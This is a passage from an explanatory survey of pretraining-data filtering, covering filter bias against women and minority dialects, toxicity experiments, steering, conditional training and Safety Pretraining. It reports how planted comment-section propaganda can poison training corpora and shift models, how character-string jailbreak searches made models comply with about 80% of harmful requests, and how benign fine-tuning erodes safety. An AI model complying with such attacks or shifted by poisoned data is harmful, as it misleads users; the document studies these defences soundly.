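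Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern after filtering the training corpus itself. A model trained on ordinary C4 predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, but models trained on filtered versions did worse on the sentences about female actors. Filtering also worsened prediction more for African American English than for White-aligned English. Perspective still gave some output from the most strictly filtered model a toxicity score above 0.5, and 30.2% of this high-scoring output contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most of the high-scoring output from the strongly detoxified models to be harmless.

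Gururangan and colleagues used a quality filter to score 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Newspapers from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. A rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees went with a rise of one point in the average score, and the demographic factors together explained about 14% of the variation between schools. An article's subject mattered more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food.

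*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) applied ten quality and language filters to pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves. A filter trained on pages linked from Reddit favoured game developers and software engineers over estate agents and home inspectors. Nearly every filter favoured individuals' pages over the polished pages of organisations, the reverse of what the researchers had expected. One English-detection filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, partly because it mistook local names for another language and partly because many of the pages were bilingual. A country's wealth had no significant effect. None of these were harm filters, so a group's text may already be scarcer before harm filtering begins.

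### The 2026 benchmark

After surveying developers' practices, Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on the same text. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from a 2024 Common Crawl archive. They used software to find people's names in these documents and match them with Wikidata, a public database that records gender, birthplace and ethnic group. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people, whom they divided into Western and post-colonial men and women. They counted minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans, as post-colonial. The table shows what share of each group's mentions the filters removed.

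| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list (used for C4) | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
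| Quality filter based on Reddit links | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

All five harm filters removed more mentions of women than of men, although Perspective's differences were tiny and Hatebase removed slightly fewer mentions of Western women than of post-colonial men. The two quality filters removed more mentions of men. They also removed far more text overall, so combining one of them with the Shutterstock list could raise the proportion of mentions that refer to women.

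The word lists and classifiers flag different text, so a developer who picks one is also choosing a definition of harm, perhaps without realising it. The Shutterstock list's most frequent matches were "dick", which is also a man's name, "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Hatebase, a list of slurs, matched "slave" most often and "married to" next, so it could flag facts about history or family. The classifiers overlapped only partly, with profanity-check flagging 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged.

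The benchmark doesn't show how many removals were mistakes. Among Western women, the harm filters removed pornographic actors most often, and a developer who wants to exclude pornography would consider many of those removals correct. The results also cover only people prominent enough to have a Wikipedia page, so a private person's blog post about her own illness would not count.

The quality filters in the study failed to remove most toxic text and, more surprisingly, kept a larger share of the sentences that a harm filter had flagged than of sentences overall. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences but at least 90.5% of the flagged ones. The Reddit-based filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. A quality filter used alone would therefore slightly increase the share of flagged sentences in the corpus.

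### Do people agree with the filters?

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran seven automatic systems on Common Crawl sentences that mentioned people's gender or region of origin, and compared the results with human judgement. Four of the systems were filters: the Shutterstock and Hatebase lists, Dolma's classifier, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The other three were guardrails, which are models that check prompts and answers once people are using an assistant: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and an academic model called MD-Judge.

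The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men. All three guardrails showed gaps in the same direction, while Hatebase flagged a slightly smaller share of transgender mentions than cisgender ones because its slurs target other groups. These percentages come from a set of 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they don't measure how likely an ordinary sentence about a transgender person is to be flagged.

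In the audit's most extreme result, the Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central America, and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%. Stranisci and colleagues treat this as bias against the region, but rates so close to 100% might also arise if many of the sentences came from a batch of similar sexual pages.

For the human comparison, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters had flagged and 91.3% of the text that guardrails had flagged. The first figure is close to the 85% in the base-rate example, though this may be a coincidence. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. These are probably harder to judge than most, so the filters might well do better on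 an ordinary sample. Two students are also too few to represent public opinion, and they disagreed on 15% of the sentences.

The students most often kept a sentence because it held practical information, a reason given for 76 sentences. Dolma's classifier had flagged one explaining that doctors scrape a little skin off a wart to look for blood clots. Another 54 sentences expressed a political view that the students thought a model should encounter. Similar sentences sometimes led to opposite decisions, and a more accurate classifier can't settle such disagreements about what counts as harm. The annotations favoured removing an advertisement for webcam performers because it treated sex workers as objects, but keeping one for call girls in Hyderabad because sex workers might otherwise go unrepresented.

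### What gets through

A filter with a recall of 90% misses one harmful document in ten. If 1% of a pool of 200 billion documents were harmful, the filter would miss 200 million, though later steps would discard most of these for other reasons. Blocklists probably do much worse on hateful text, because, as Dodge and colleagues point out, people can express contempt through innuendo without using any listed word. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) notes that toxic text remains in most corpora after developers filter them by site and by bad words.

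Stranisci and colleagues looked for harmful text the filters had missed by running the guardrails on 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. Each guardrail labeled between 3,921 and 10,800 of them unsafe. Of Llama Guard's unsafe labels, 33.9% were for privacy and 34.7% for intellectual property, which none of the filters was designed to detect. A pipeline may have other tools for these, as Reflection AI's does for sensitive personal details. MD-Judge's labels point to a more serious problem with the filters, because it put 2,948 sentences in its category for toxicity and harmful representation, which covers the hate that three of the four filters target.

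The guardrails are a poor measure of what the filters missed, however, because the students would have kept most of what the guardrails flagged. The sentences that the students wanted to remove are clearer evidence. Among these, all four filters passed the webcam advertisement, a sales pitch for cannabis sweets, and an escort advertisement that the annotations classed as racialised objectification. None contains an insult, and all three use the cheerful language of ordinary marketing.

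Propaganda can be just as inconspicuous. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text planted in public comment sections would reach a training corpus. They simulated this on stored copies of web pages rather than live sites, using the filtering steps behind Dolma 3, the corpus for OLMo 3.

| Stage | Share that passes |
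|---|---|
| Crawled pages with a comment section | 3.4% |
| Planted comments that survive text extraction | 71.9% |
| Of those, comments that survive all filtering | 5.5% |
| Crawled documents that could end up carrying planted text | 0.13% |

The final share is small, but Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 is also small, at 0.067%. Filtering kept 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments, and Graf and colleagues found that replacing those comments with planted ones had no significant effect on that rate. The filters evidently removed pages for their general form or quality, regardless of the planted claim. This pipeline had no toxicity classifier, but one would probably have made little difference, since a polite recommendation of one car maker over another isn't toxic. Some developers now use a language model to rewrite documents and improve their quality. When a model rewrote these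 documents, about two-thirds of the planted claims survived.

Text that gets past a filter can have some influence on a model. Graf and colleagues pretrained small models on corpora with planted opinions about competing companies, and the base models shifted towards the favoured company. Fine-tuning on clean data weakened the effect, and at 709 million parameters less than 15% of it remained.

Quality filters don't reliably catch false claims either. Gururangan and colleagues used the GPT-3 filter to score about 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. The filter can detect little besides style, and unreliable outlets write in much the same style as reliable ones.

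### Remedies and their limits

One remedy leaves the filter alone and corrects the balance afterwards. OpenAI noticed that its filters for DALL·E 2 had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in image captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. Asked for pictures of a chief executive, a model trained on the filtered images produced almost only men. OpenAI therefore trained a second classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and gave each remaining image *x* the weight

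*w*(*x*) = P(unfiltered | *x*) / P(filtered | *x*)

If the classifier gave an image an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered collection, the image received a weight of 4, as if it appeared four times in the training data. OpenAI kept this classifier simple so that it would learn broad categories rather than the filter's exact rule. After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were each within about 1% of their original levels.

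Reweighting restores the proportions of the original collection, including any bias it had, but it can't bring back what the filter removed. To return African American English to its earlier proportion relative to White-aligned English in C4, a developer would have to count each surviving document about 1.6 times. Those documents contain none of the words on the filter's blocklist, so the model would see more of an unusually polite version of the dialect. Loosening the filter avoids this problem but admits more harmful material. OpenAI later did this, and the *DALL·E 3 System Card* credits less selective filters with a larger training set and less bias against generating images of women.

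A second remedy is a classifier that takes context into account. Microsoft researchers built one called HarmFormer, described in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), which uses intent to separate pages about a harmful topic from toxic pages. In principle, it could keep the support thread, which discusses violence to help someone escape it. But the audit of guardrails suggests that models able to use context can still rely heavily on sexual vocabulary. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, both large language models that can take a whole sentence into account, agreed with the crude Shutterstock word list at about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The base-rate problem also remains, because even a classifier that uses context needs a very low false-positive rate before most of what it flags is harmful.

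Developers could also publish more about their filters' errors. *Safety Pretraining* proposes a report card for each corpus, showing how safety scores are distributed and how often several kinds of harmful phrase occur per million tokens. This would reveal some of the remaining harm. To reveal wrongful removals, Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers release word lists with figures on how often the lists flag text about different groups.

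Finally, a developer can remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. A later section examines this method as a way to limit knowledge. C4's blocklist discarded about 42 billion tokens, many of which must have been harmless words on pages that contained a listed one. Removing only the listed words would have kept nearly all of that text. Token removal suits harm that is confined to particular words or passages. It would do little about a polite argument for racial hierarchy, in which no single word is objectionable.

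## Does a model that saw less toxic text behave better?

Harm filters make mistakes, but they do reduce the amount of toxic text in a model's training data. A language model imitates its training text, so a model trained on filtered text should write less toxic text. Experiments largely confirm this for base models. But most people use models that have been through post-training, and some evidence suggests that a model trained on little toxic text is harder to correct at that stage.

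### Measuring toxicity

Many of these experiments use *RealToxicityPrompts*, a test that Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built from 100,000 sentences found on web pages. They drew equal numbers from four bands of Perspective toxicity score and cut each sentence in half. A model writes 25 continuations of each first half, each up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective scores them. The toxicity probability is the share of first halves for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest continuation score for each first half, averaged over all first halves.

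Both measures describe a model's worst output, not its typical output. GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 48% on openings that were not themselves toxic. If every opening were equally risky and the continuations independent, the chance *q* that a single continuation is toxic would satisfy

1 − (1 − *q*)²⁵ = 0.48

which makes *q* about 2.6%.

Another common test set, ToxiGen, contains toxic and benign statements about 13 demographic groups, including ethnic and sexual minorities and disabled people. Researchers use it to test recognition, by asking a model whether a statement is toxic, or generation, by having the model continue a statement and scoring the result. A model can be good at recognising toxic text and still produce a lot of it.

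Researchers usually score model outputs with Perspective, which is more accurate on human writing than on machine writing. When Gehman and two co-authors rated samples themselves, their ratings correlated with Perspective's scores at 0.83 for web documents and 0.65 for text by GPT-2. Perspective's tendency to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities also affects these tests. If a developer also filters training data with Perspective, the filter and the test make the same errors, and both miss politely worded racism.

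Gehman and colleagues also ran an early test of whether training on less toxic text makes a model less toxic. When they continued GPT-2's pretraining on non-toxic web documents, its toxicity probability on harmless openings fell from 48% to 23%. Using toxic documents instead raised it to 77%. The opening also matters a great deal. CTRL, a model that can imitate a chosen type of source, had a toxicity probability of 44% on harmless openings even when set to write like Wikipedia. But CTRL had also learned from ordinary web pages, so this result is weak evidence about a model trained on Wikipedia alone.

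### What filtering does to a base model

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, changing one property of the corpus at a time. To test toxicity filtering, they removed documents that scored above a chosen Perspective threshold. They did this separately for C4 without its blocklist and for the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that includes books, research papers and code. The table shows the C4 results as average changes relative to the model trained on the full corpus.

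| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Score below 0.06 | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

These thresholds aren't comparable between studies. A threshold of 0.5 removed about a quarter of this corpus but would have removed less than 1% of the standard C4 that Welbl and colleagues used, probably in part because C4's blocklist had already removed some of its toxic text.

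The strictest filter more than halved toxic output on harmless openings, from 41.8% to 19.8%, and cut it by about a third on toxic openings, from 84.6% to 55.0%. Stricter filtering may never bring these rates to zero, since *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image models produced some unsafe images even when trained only on images labelled safe.

Recognition fell most on the hardest material. On a set of posts designed to fool hate-speech classifiers, the model's score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while on an easier test of offensiveness it fell only from 91.2 to 89.4. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on labelled examples of each task, but this didn't make up for the missing pretraining text. An assistant that helps moderate a support forum needs to recognise toxic posts. The smaller changes in the table may be noise, though. The study gives two scores for the unfiltered C4 model on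 the easier test, 91.2 and 93.1, and that gap is wider than most of the average losses in recognition.

Longpre and colleagues concede that question-answering scores may have fallen simply because filtering left less text to train on. Corpus size can't be the whole explanation, because a quality filter that kept only 46% of C4 raised those scores by 0.7. But a quality filter is meant to discard text that is of little use for training, while a strict toxicity filter also removes novels and news reports.

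Two later experiments address corpus size directly. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used very small models and a corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences made the models significantly less biased and slightly less capable. Removing the same number of harmless sentences reduced capability just as much but didn't reduce bias as much. So at that scale, the toxic sentences caused some of the bias, and the smaller corpus caused the loss of capability.

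In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) replaced each toxic document in the corpus with a clean one, keeping the corpus the same size. A 1-billion-parameter model's expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.585 to 0.375, and its accuracy at predicting the last word of a story passage fell from 50.9% to 49.1%. The toxicity figure is a best case for filtering because the same classifier filtered the corpus and judged the output.

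A developer who leaves out whole sources faces much the same trade-off. When Longpre and colleagues removed all books from the Pile, toxic generation fell by 6.2, but recognition of toxic text fell by 1.3 and question answering by 2.7. Books were the most profane and sexually explicit part of the collection, yet a quality classifier rated them among the highest. This may help explain why all four of the study's quality filters increased toxic generation, by 7.3 to 11.1. Removing Wikipedia increased toxic generation by 4.2.

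### Adding toxic text on purpose

Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should protect a model's ability to recognise toxic text during pretraining and curb its toxic output later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a bolder version of this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 and posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. The board is notorious for racist and obscene discussion. Its posts made up between 0% and 25% of the corpus, in steps of five percentage points. The amount of C4 stayed constant, so no model had less clean text than another, and the total ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. The researchers trained each version twice from different random starting points.

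They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The simplest was to instruct the models to be respectful and unbiased. Another was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. They tested steering at three strengths. They also used supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the preference-training algorithm described earlier. The table compares the model that saw no 4chan text with the one that saw 10%. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100. Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so a rise in loss suggests that its general ability has been damaged.

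| Treatment | ToxiGen: 0% / 10% | RealToxicityPrompts: 0% / 10% | Loss: 0% / 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 / 49.50 | 31.15 / 46.08 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.12 / 29.07 | 31.00 / 24.84 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 / 16.25 | 24.83 / 20.09 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 / 8.19 | 20.41 / 14.28 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 / 2.63 | 13.33 / 7.11 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
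| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 / 37.62 | 28.00 / 25.78 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 / 27.45 | 29.67 / 13.02 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

The model that had seen 4chan was, as expected, more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but it was less toxic after every treatment. With steering, toxicity on ToxiGen fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%, then increased but stayed below the clean model's. The best share varied slightly by method. After DPO, for example, the model with 15% 4chan text had the lowest ToxiGen score, 26.88.

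The strong steering that produced the most striking figures, 2.63 and 7.11, also raised that model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which means that it typically gave the correct next word only a little over half the probability it had given before. It is fairer to compare models with similar losses, such as the 10% model under medium steering (2.85) and the clean model under strong steering (2.88). Of these two, the 10% model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33).

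The DPO result is more persuasive. The two models had almost equal losses after DPO, yet the 10% model scored 13.02 on RealToxicityPrompts and the clean model 29.67. DPO is also much closer than steering to what developers do in practice. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites AxBench, a comparison in which steering performed poorly beside simple instructions and fine-tuning. But after supervised fine-tuning, the most widely used method, the gap was only about two points.

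Li and colleagues also attacked the models with an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that will make a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, both models complied with about 80% of the harmful requests in the test set. With strong steering, the clean model complied with 46% and the 10% model with 38.5%. The difference between the steered models is 15 requests out of 200, which could easily be chance, and the 10% model's higher loss suggests that it was also less able to give a coherent answer.

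### Why toxic text might make a model easier to correct

Li and colleagues attribute the result to the way a model stores concepts. A concept, or feature, often corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity, like the character traits behind persona vectors. A model generally has more features to store than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles and some overlap, which is called superposition.

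To measure it, Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature *i* as

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all other features *j*

Each *v* has length 1, so the product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. An entanglement of 0 means a feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. The definition ignores the sign because features that point in opposite directions also interfere with each other. Strengthening one weakens the other by the same amount.

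Some entanglement is unavoidable. If a model stores *N* features in *M* dimensions, and *N* is larger than *M*, the highest entanglement among them is at least

√((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*))

Li and colleagues trained a toy model with 4 dimensions on 12 repeating sequences, treating each sequence as a feature. The limit is then √(8/44), or about 0.43. The sequences came from three sources, and the researchers varied the amount of data from one source, training ten models for each amount. When that source was rare, its features were highly entangled. As it became more common, their entanglement fell towards that of the other features, about 0.8. This is well above 0.43, so training didn't find the most even arrangement.

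Steering shows why entanglement matters. Suppose it moves the model's activity a distance *α* away from the toxicity direction *v*ₜ. The model's reading of any other feature *j* then changes by

−*α*(*v*ₜ · *v*ⱼ)

Suppose *α* is 10 and feature *j* represents informal speech. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.8, steering away from toxicity reduces informality by 8, and the model loses much of its ability to write casually. If the cosine is 0.2, informality falls by only 2, and a developer can steer harder before doing the same damage. A rare concept may also be hard to locate. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction estimated from a limited set of examples can pick up other things that happen to appear alongside the concept.

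Li and colleagues examined the actual language models with probes, simple classifiers that try to read a concept from a model's internal activity. They fitted one to each of OLMo-1B's 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between words, and tested whether it could identify toxic ToxiGen statements. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean model. The 4chan model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which mattered more for steering because steering acted only on the 30 most accurate heads. Among the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction, the researchers counted about 11 toxic ones for the 4chan model and 6 for the clean model.

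Other research supports the link between frequency and clear representation. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, 2025) found that a model is more likely to represent a factual relation, such as that between a country and its capital, as a simple direction if the paired terms often occur together in its pretraining text. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) found that models become steerable for different concepts at different points in training, as each concept becomes easier to separate from others.

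Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy model, so the explanation is still incomplete. A probe can detect a concept accurately even if the concept's direction overlaps with several others. Detecting a concept also doesn't guarantee that steering can control it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that are present inside a model but not aligned with its output, so ordinary steering has no effect on them.

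The loss figures also only partly fit the explanation. Strong steering raised the 10% model's loss by 0.61 and the clean model's by 0.28, but if toxicity were less entangled in the 10% model, steering at a given strength should have damaged that model less. The larger increase may be because the same setting produces a larger shift in the 10% model. Steering did raise the 10% model's loss less relative to the toxicity it removed. Medium steering lowered its ToxiGen score by 41 points and raised its loss by 0.23, while strong steering lowered the clean model's score by 22 points and raised its loss by 0.28.

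### How far the result extends

The experiment by Li and colleagues is too narrow to give the "definitive answer" they claim on whether to filter toxic data. They trained their models on about a thousandth as much text as Reflection AI used for Beam. The difference matters because a model may need a certain number of examples, rather than a certain share of the corpus, to represent a concept distinctly. The 10% model was trained on a little over 2 billion tokens of 4chan. If 0.1% of a corpus as large as Beam's were toxic, it would contain about 24 billion toxic tokens, so even a large model trained on heavily filtered data might already represent toxicity well. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication with a larger model.

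The choice of 4chan also limits the result. The board has a distinctive style, and a model may learn to recognize that style rather than toxicity in general. The steering results are consistent with this. The 10% model's advantage was much larger on ToxiGen, whose toxic statements target many of the same groups as the board's users do, than on RealToxicityPrompts, which comes from ordinary web pages. But the advantage was larger on RealToxicityPrompts after the instruction, supervised fine-tuning or DPO, which is evidence against this explanation. In any case, training on 4chan might not make contempt in polite academic prose any easier to suppress.

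The experiment also didn't compare a filtered crawl with an unfiltered one. C4 had already been filtered with a blocklist, and a corpus with 10% 4chan text is much more toxic than the ordinary web. Li and colleagues call a 25% share exaggerated and advise developers to find the right proportion by experiment. The evidence that toxic text improves general ability is weaker still. With equal numbers of training tokens, accuracy on the MMLU exam rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20%, on a test where guessing scores 25%.

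A developer who followed the recipe would also depend heavily on post-training. Without it, the 10% model is the more toxic of the two, and anyone who downloads an open model can switch off steering. If Ji and colleagues are right that later fine-tuning pulls a model back towards its pretraining behaviour, the 10% model would be pulled towards more toxic behaviour than the other model. Li and colleagues didn't test this by fine-tuning their detoxified models further.

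Finally, toxicity was the only disposition they tried to change. It is unusually easy to measure, because a classifier can score a 20-token continuation. Flattery or a willingness to deceive may take a whole conversation to detect, and examples of them are harder to find in a corpus. The Alignment Pretraining experiment, covered in the next section, added a different kind of bad text, about AI systems that misbehave.

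Some developers still filter. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, describes removing the most toxic 5% of documents in each of nine languages. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), by researchers at Google, describes a compromise in which a language model rewrote posts from the same 4chan collection, removing the abuse but keeping any useful facts.

### Filtering followed by post-training

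Li and colleagues found that filtered models can be harder to make safe. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a similar result from *Safety Pretraining*, where filtered models were sometimes less robust than unfiltered ones to certain attacks after safety fine-tuning.

Filtering out knowledge of a subject can make it easier to train a model to refuse questions about that subject, depending on how the filtering is done. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the pretraining data of 1.8-billion-parameter models, then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. A model trained with individual medical tokens hidden refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. A model trained with whole medical documents removed refused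 ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford argue that this doesn't contradict the research on toxicity. A model that has never seen medical vocabulary can refuse whenever it meets unfamiliar words. A model can't recognize toxic language this way, because the same words also appear in harmless sentences, and it has to judge how a speaker is using them. As evidence, they found that the filtered models could tell medical text from other text about as well as the unfiltered model, but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease.

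Coalson and colleagues made the closest comparison between filtering and post-training for toxicity. Filtering lowered their 1-billion-parameter model's expected maximum toxicity to 0.375, while DPO on the unfiltered model lowered it to 0.437. This counts against relying on post-training alone, at least in small models. But they didn't apply DPO to the filtered model, so we can't tell from their results whether filtering makes later correction harder.

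Their own method keeps the toxic text in the corpus and trains the model not to reproduce it. They estimate how much each token contributes to toxic output and select up to 2% of tokens. The model then minimises

−Σ log P(ordinary tokens) + *λ* Σ log P(selected tokens)

The first term rewards the model for predicting ordinary tokens. The second penalises it for assigning high probability to the selected tokens, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Expected maximum toxicity fell to 0.118, or 0.097 with DPO added. The model also became less fluent, with perplexity on ordinary web text rising from 18.7 to 22.2.

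One test by Coalson and colleagues suggests that the resulting model can still produce toxic text. They found a direction in the model's activity that separates toxic from harmless openings. Pushing the activity one way along this direction had no effect, but pushing it the other way raised expected maximum toxicity to 1.0, the highest possible score. The model had therefore learned to suppress toxic text, although the researchers conclude that it avoids toxic concepts entirely.

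## Does adding chosen text work better than removing bad text?

Besides deleting harmful text, developers can label it as harmful, rewrite it, or add documents that show better behaviour. In most experiments that compared these methods with filtering, they changed a model's behaviour more than filtering did. But the largest gains came on tests that closely resembled the added text, and some of those gains disappeared after further training.

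### Labelling harmful text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, made an early comparison using models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. A classifier called Detoxify scored every sentence of a 3.3-billion-token corpus for toxicity. To filter the corpus, the researchers averaged the scores within each document, dropped the worst documents, and repeated the rest until the model had trained on the usual number of tokens. In the alternative, called conditional training, they kept everything and put a marker in front of each sentence. The marker meant "good" if the sentence passed a toxicity threshold and "bad" if it didn't. The model learned to predict markers and sentences together, by maximising

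log P(*c*₁, *x*₁, *c*₂, *x*₂, …, *c*ₙ, *x*ₙ)

where each *x* is a sentence and each *c* is its marker. To get text from the finished model, the researchers began with the "good" marker, and the model continued with the kind of sentence that had followed that marker in training. In the support thread from earlier sections, a quoted threat would probably get the "bad" marker and the advice around it the "good" one, so the model could learn what threats look like without writing them by default.

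The average toxicity of the model's output, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. Filtering came first or second in reducing unwanted text on all three of the study's tasks, which were avoiding toxicity, avoiding personal details and following a style guide for Python code. On the last two, however, it reduced the model's general ability more than any other method did. The comparison slightly favours conditional training, because it marked single sentences while the filter discarded whole documents. As in the experiment by Coalson and colleagues, the same classifier labelled the training text and scored the results.

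Korbak and colleagues also tried introducing the markers late, for the last half or the last tenth of training. Neither matched the scores of a model trained with them from the start. No method made the models safe against a determined user. When another language model searched for prompts that would draw out toxic text, the answers kept getting more toxic over ten rounds of attack.

### Rewriting, refusing and explaining

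*Safety Pretraining* combined several kinds of added text to train models with 1.7 billion parameters. It used classifiers to rate web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), then handled each document according to its rating.

For documents rated 1 to 3, a small Llama model wrote a new version that kept the information and explained why the subject was sensitive. One original was a factual caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history. The opening of that conversation leaves out the town and the year, so rewriting can keep a subject in the corpus but lose facts about it.

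The researchers turned documents rated 4 or 5 into refusals, dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and gives a reason. They varied the speakers' names and occupations so that the lesson wouldn't depend on the words "user" and "assistant". They then turned these dialogues into moral education texts, which explain what is wrong with the behaviour in the style of an article on an educational website.

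Finally, the researchers added a harm tag, a special token that they scattered through harmful passages at 5% of positions and never put in safe ones. The tag allows a form of guided decoding called SafeBeam. As the model writes, SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations and checks the probability the model assigns to the harm tag coming next in each. It discards the half with the highest probabilities, keeps the most fluent of the rest, and repeats this for the next token.

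The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Straight after safety training, every version had a rate near zero. The researchers therefore put the models through benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data with no intent to change safety behaviour. They used school mathematics, and differences between the versions then became clear.

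| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| With harmful text rewritten in context | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |
| With harm tags and guided decoding as well | about 8% |

*Safety Pretraining* says moral education produced the largest gain among the added texts, but by its own figures refusals lowered the rate by 8.5 points and moral education by 5.1. The researchers added each type of text on top of the previous ones, so we can't tell from the table how well any of them would work alone. The effect of the refusals is unsurprising because they are examples of the behavior the test measures. They are much like ordinary safety training moved to an earlier stage.

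The final drop, from 20% to about 8%, depends partly on guided decoding, which anyone who downloads the model can switch off, just as they can switch off steering. The timing of the tags also mattered, since the rate after the mathematics training was about 30% when the researchers introduced them only during fine-tuning.

The 43.8% for the safest text is the most surprising figure, but a five-point difference between two models would be weak evidence by itself. A follow-up by an overlapping team, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), supports the finding. The team trained four similar models on safe text only, then switched three of them to the full set of added texts after 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion training tokens. The fourth never switched, and it was the least safe base model under ordinary sampling, in which a model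 picks at random from its most likely next tokens.

The best time to switch depended on how the model would be used. With ordinary sampling, base models were safest after a switch at 20% or 60%, and a switch at about 20% held up best after benign fine-tuning. With guided decoding, starting immediately worked best, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the harm tag goes with. But against attacks that searched for a string of characters to break the model, guided decoding worked better after a delay. An early start didn't reduce general ability. Models given added text from the beginning averaged 37.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 36.1% for models given safe text alone. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that a later switch also means less added text in total, though safety didn't simply rise with the amount. *Deep Ignorance* retested some of the earlier models, and a later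 section covers the results.

### Adding stories and reports about well-behaved AI

Some text might teach bad behaviour without containing anything toxic. The web contains many novels about murderous computers and many papers on how AI systems could deceive people. A model that learns to predict this text may come to expect such behaviour from an AI, and post-training then teaches the model to act in the role of an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this idea, known as self-fulfilling misalignment, by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on.

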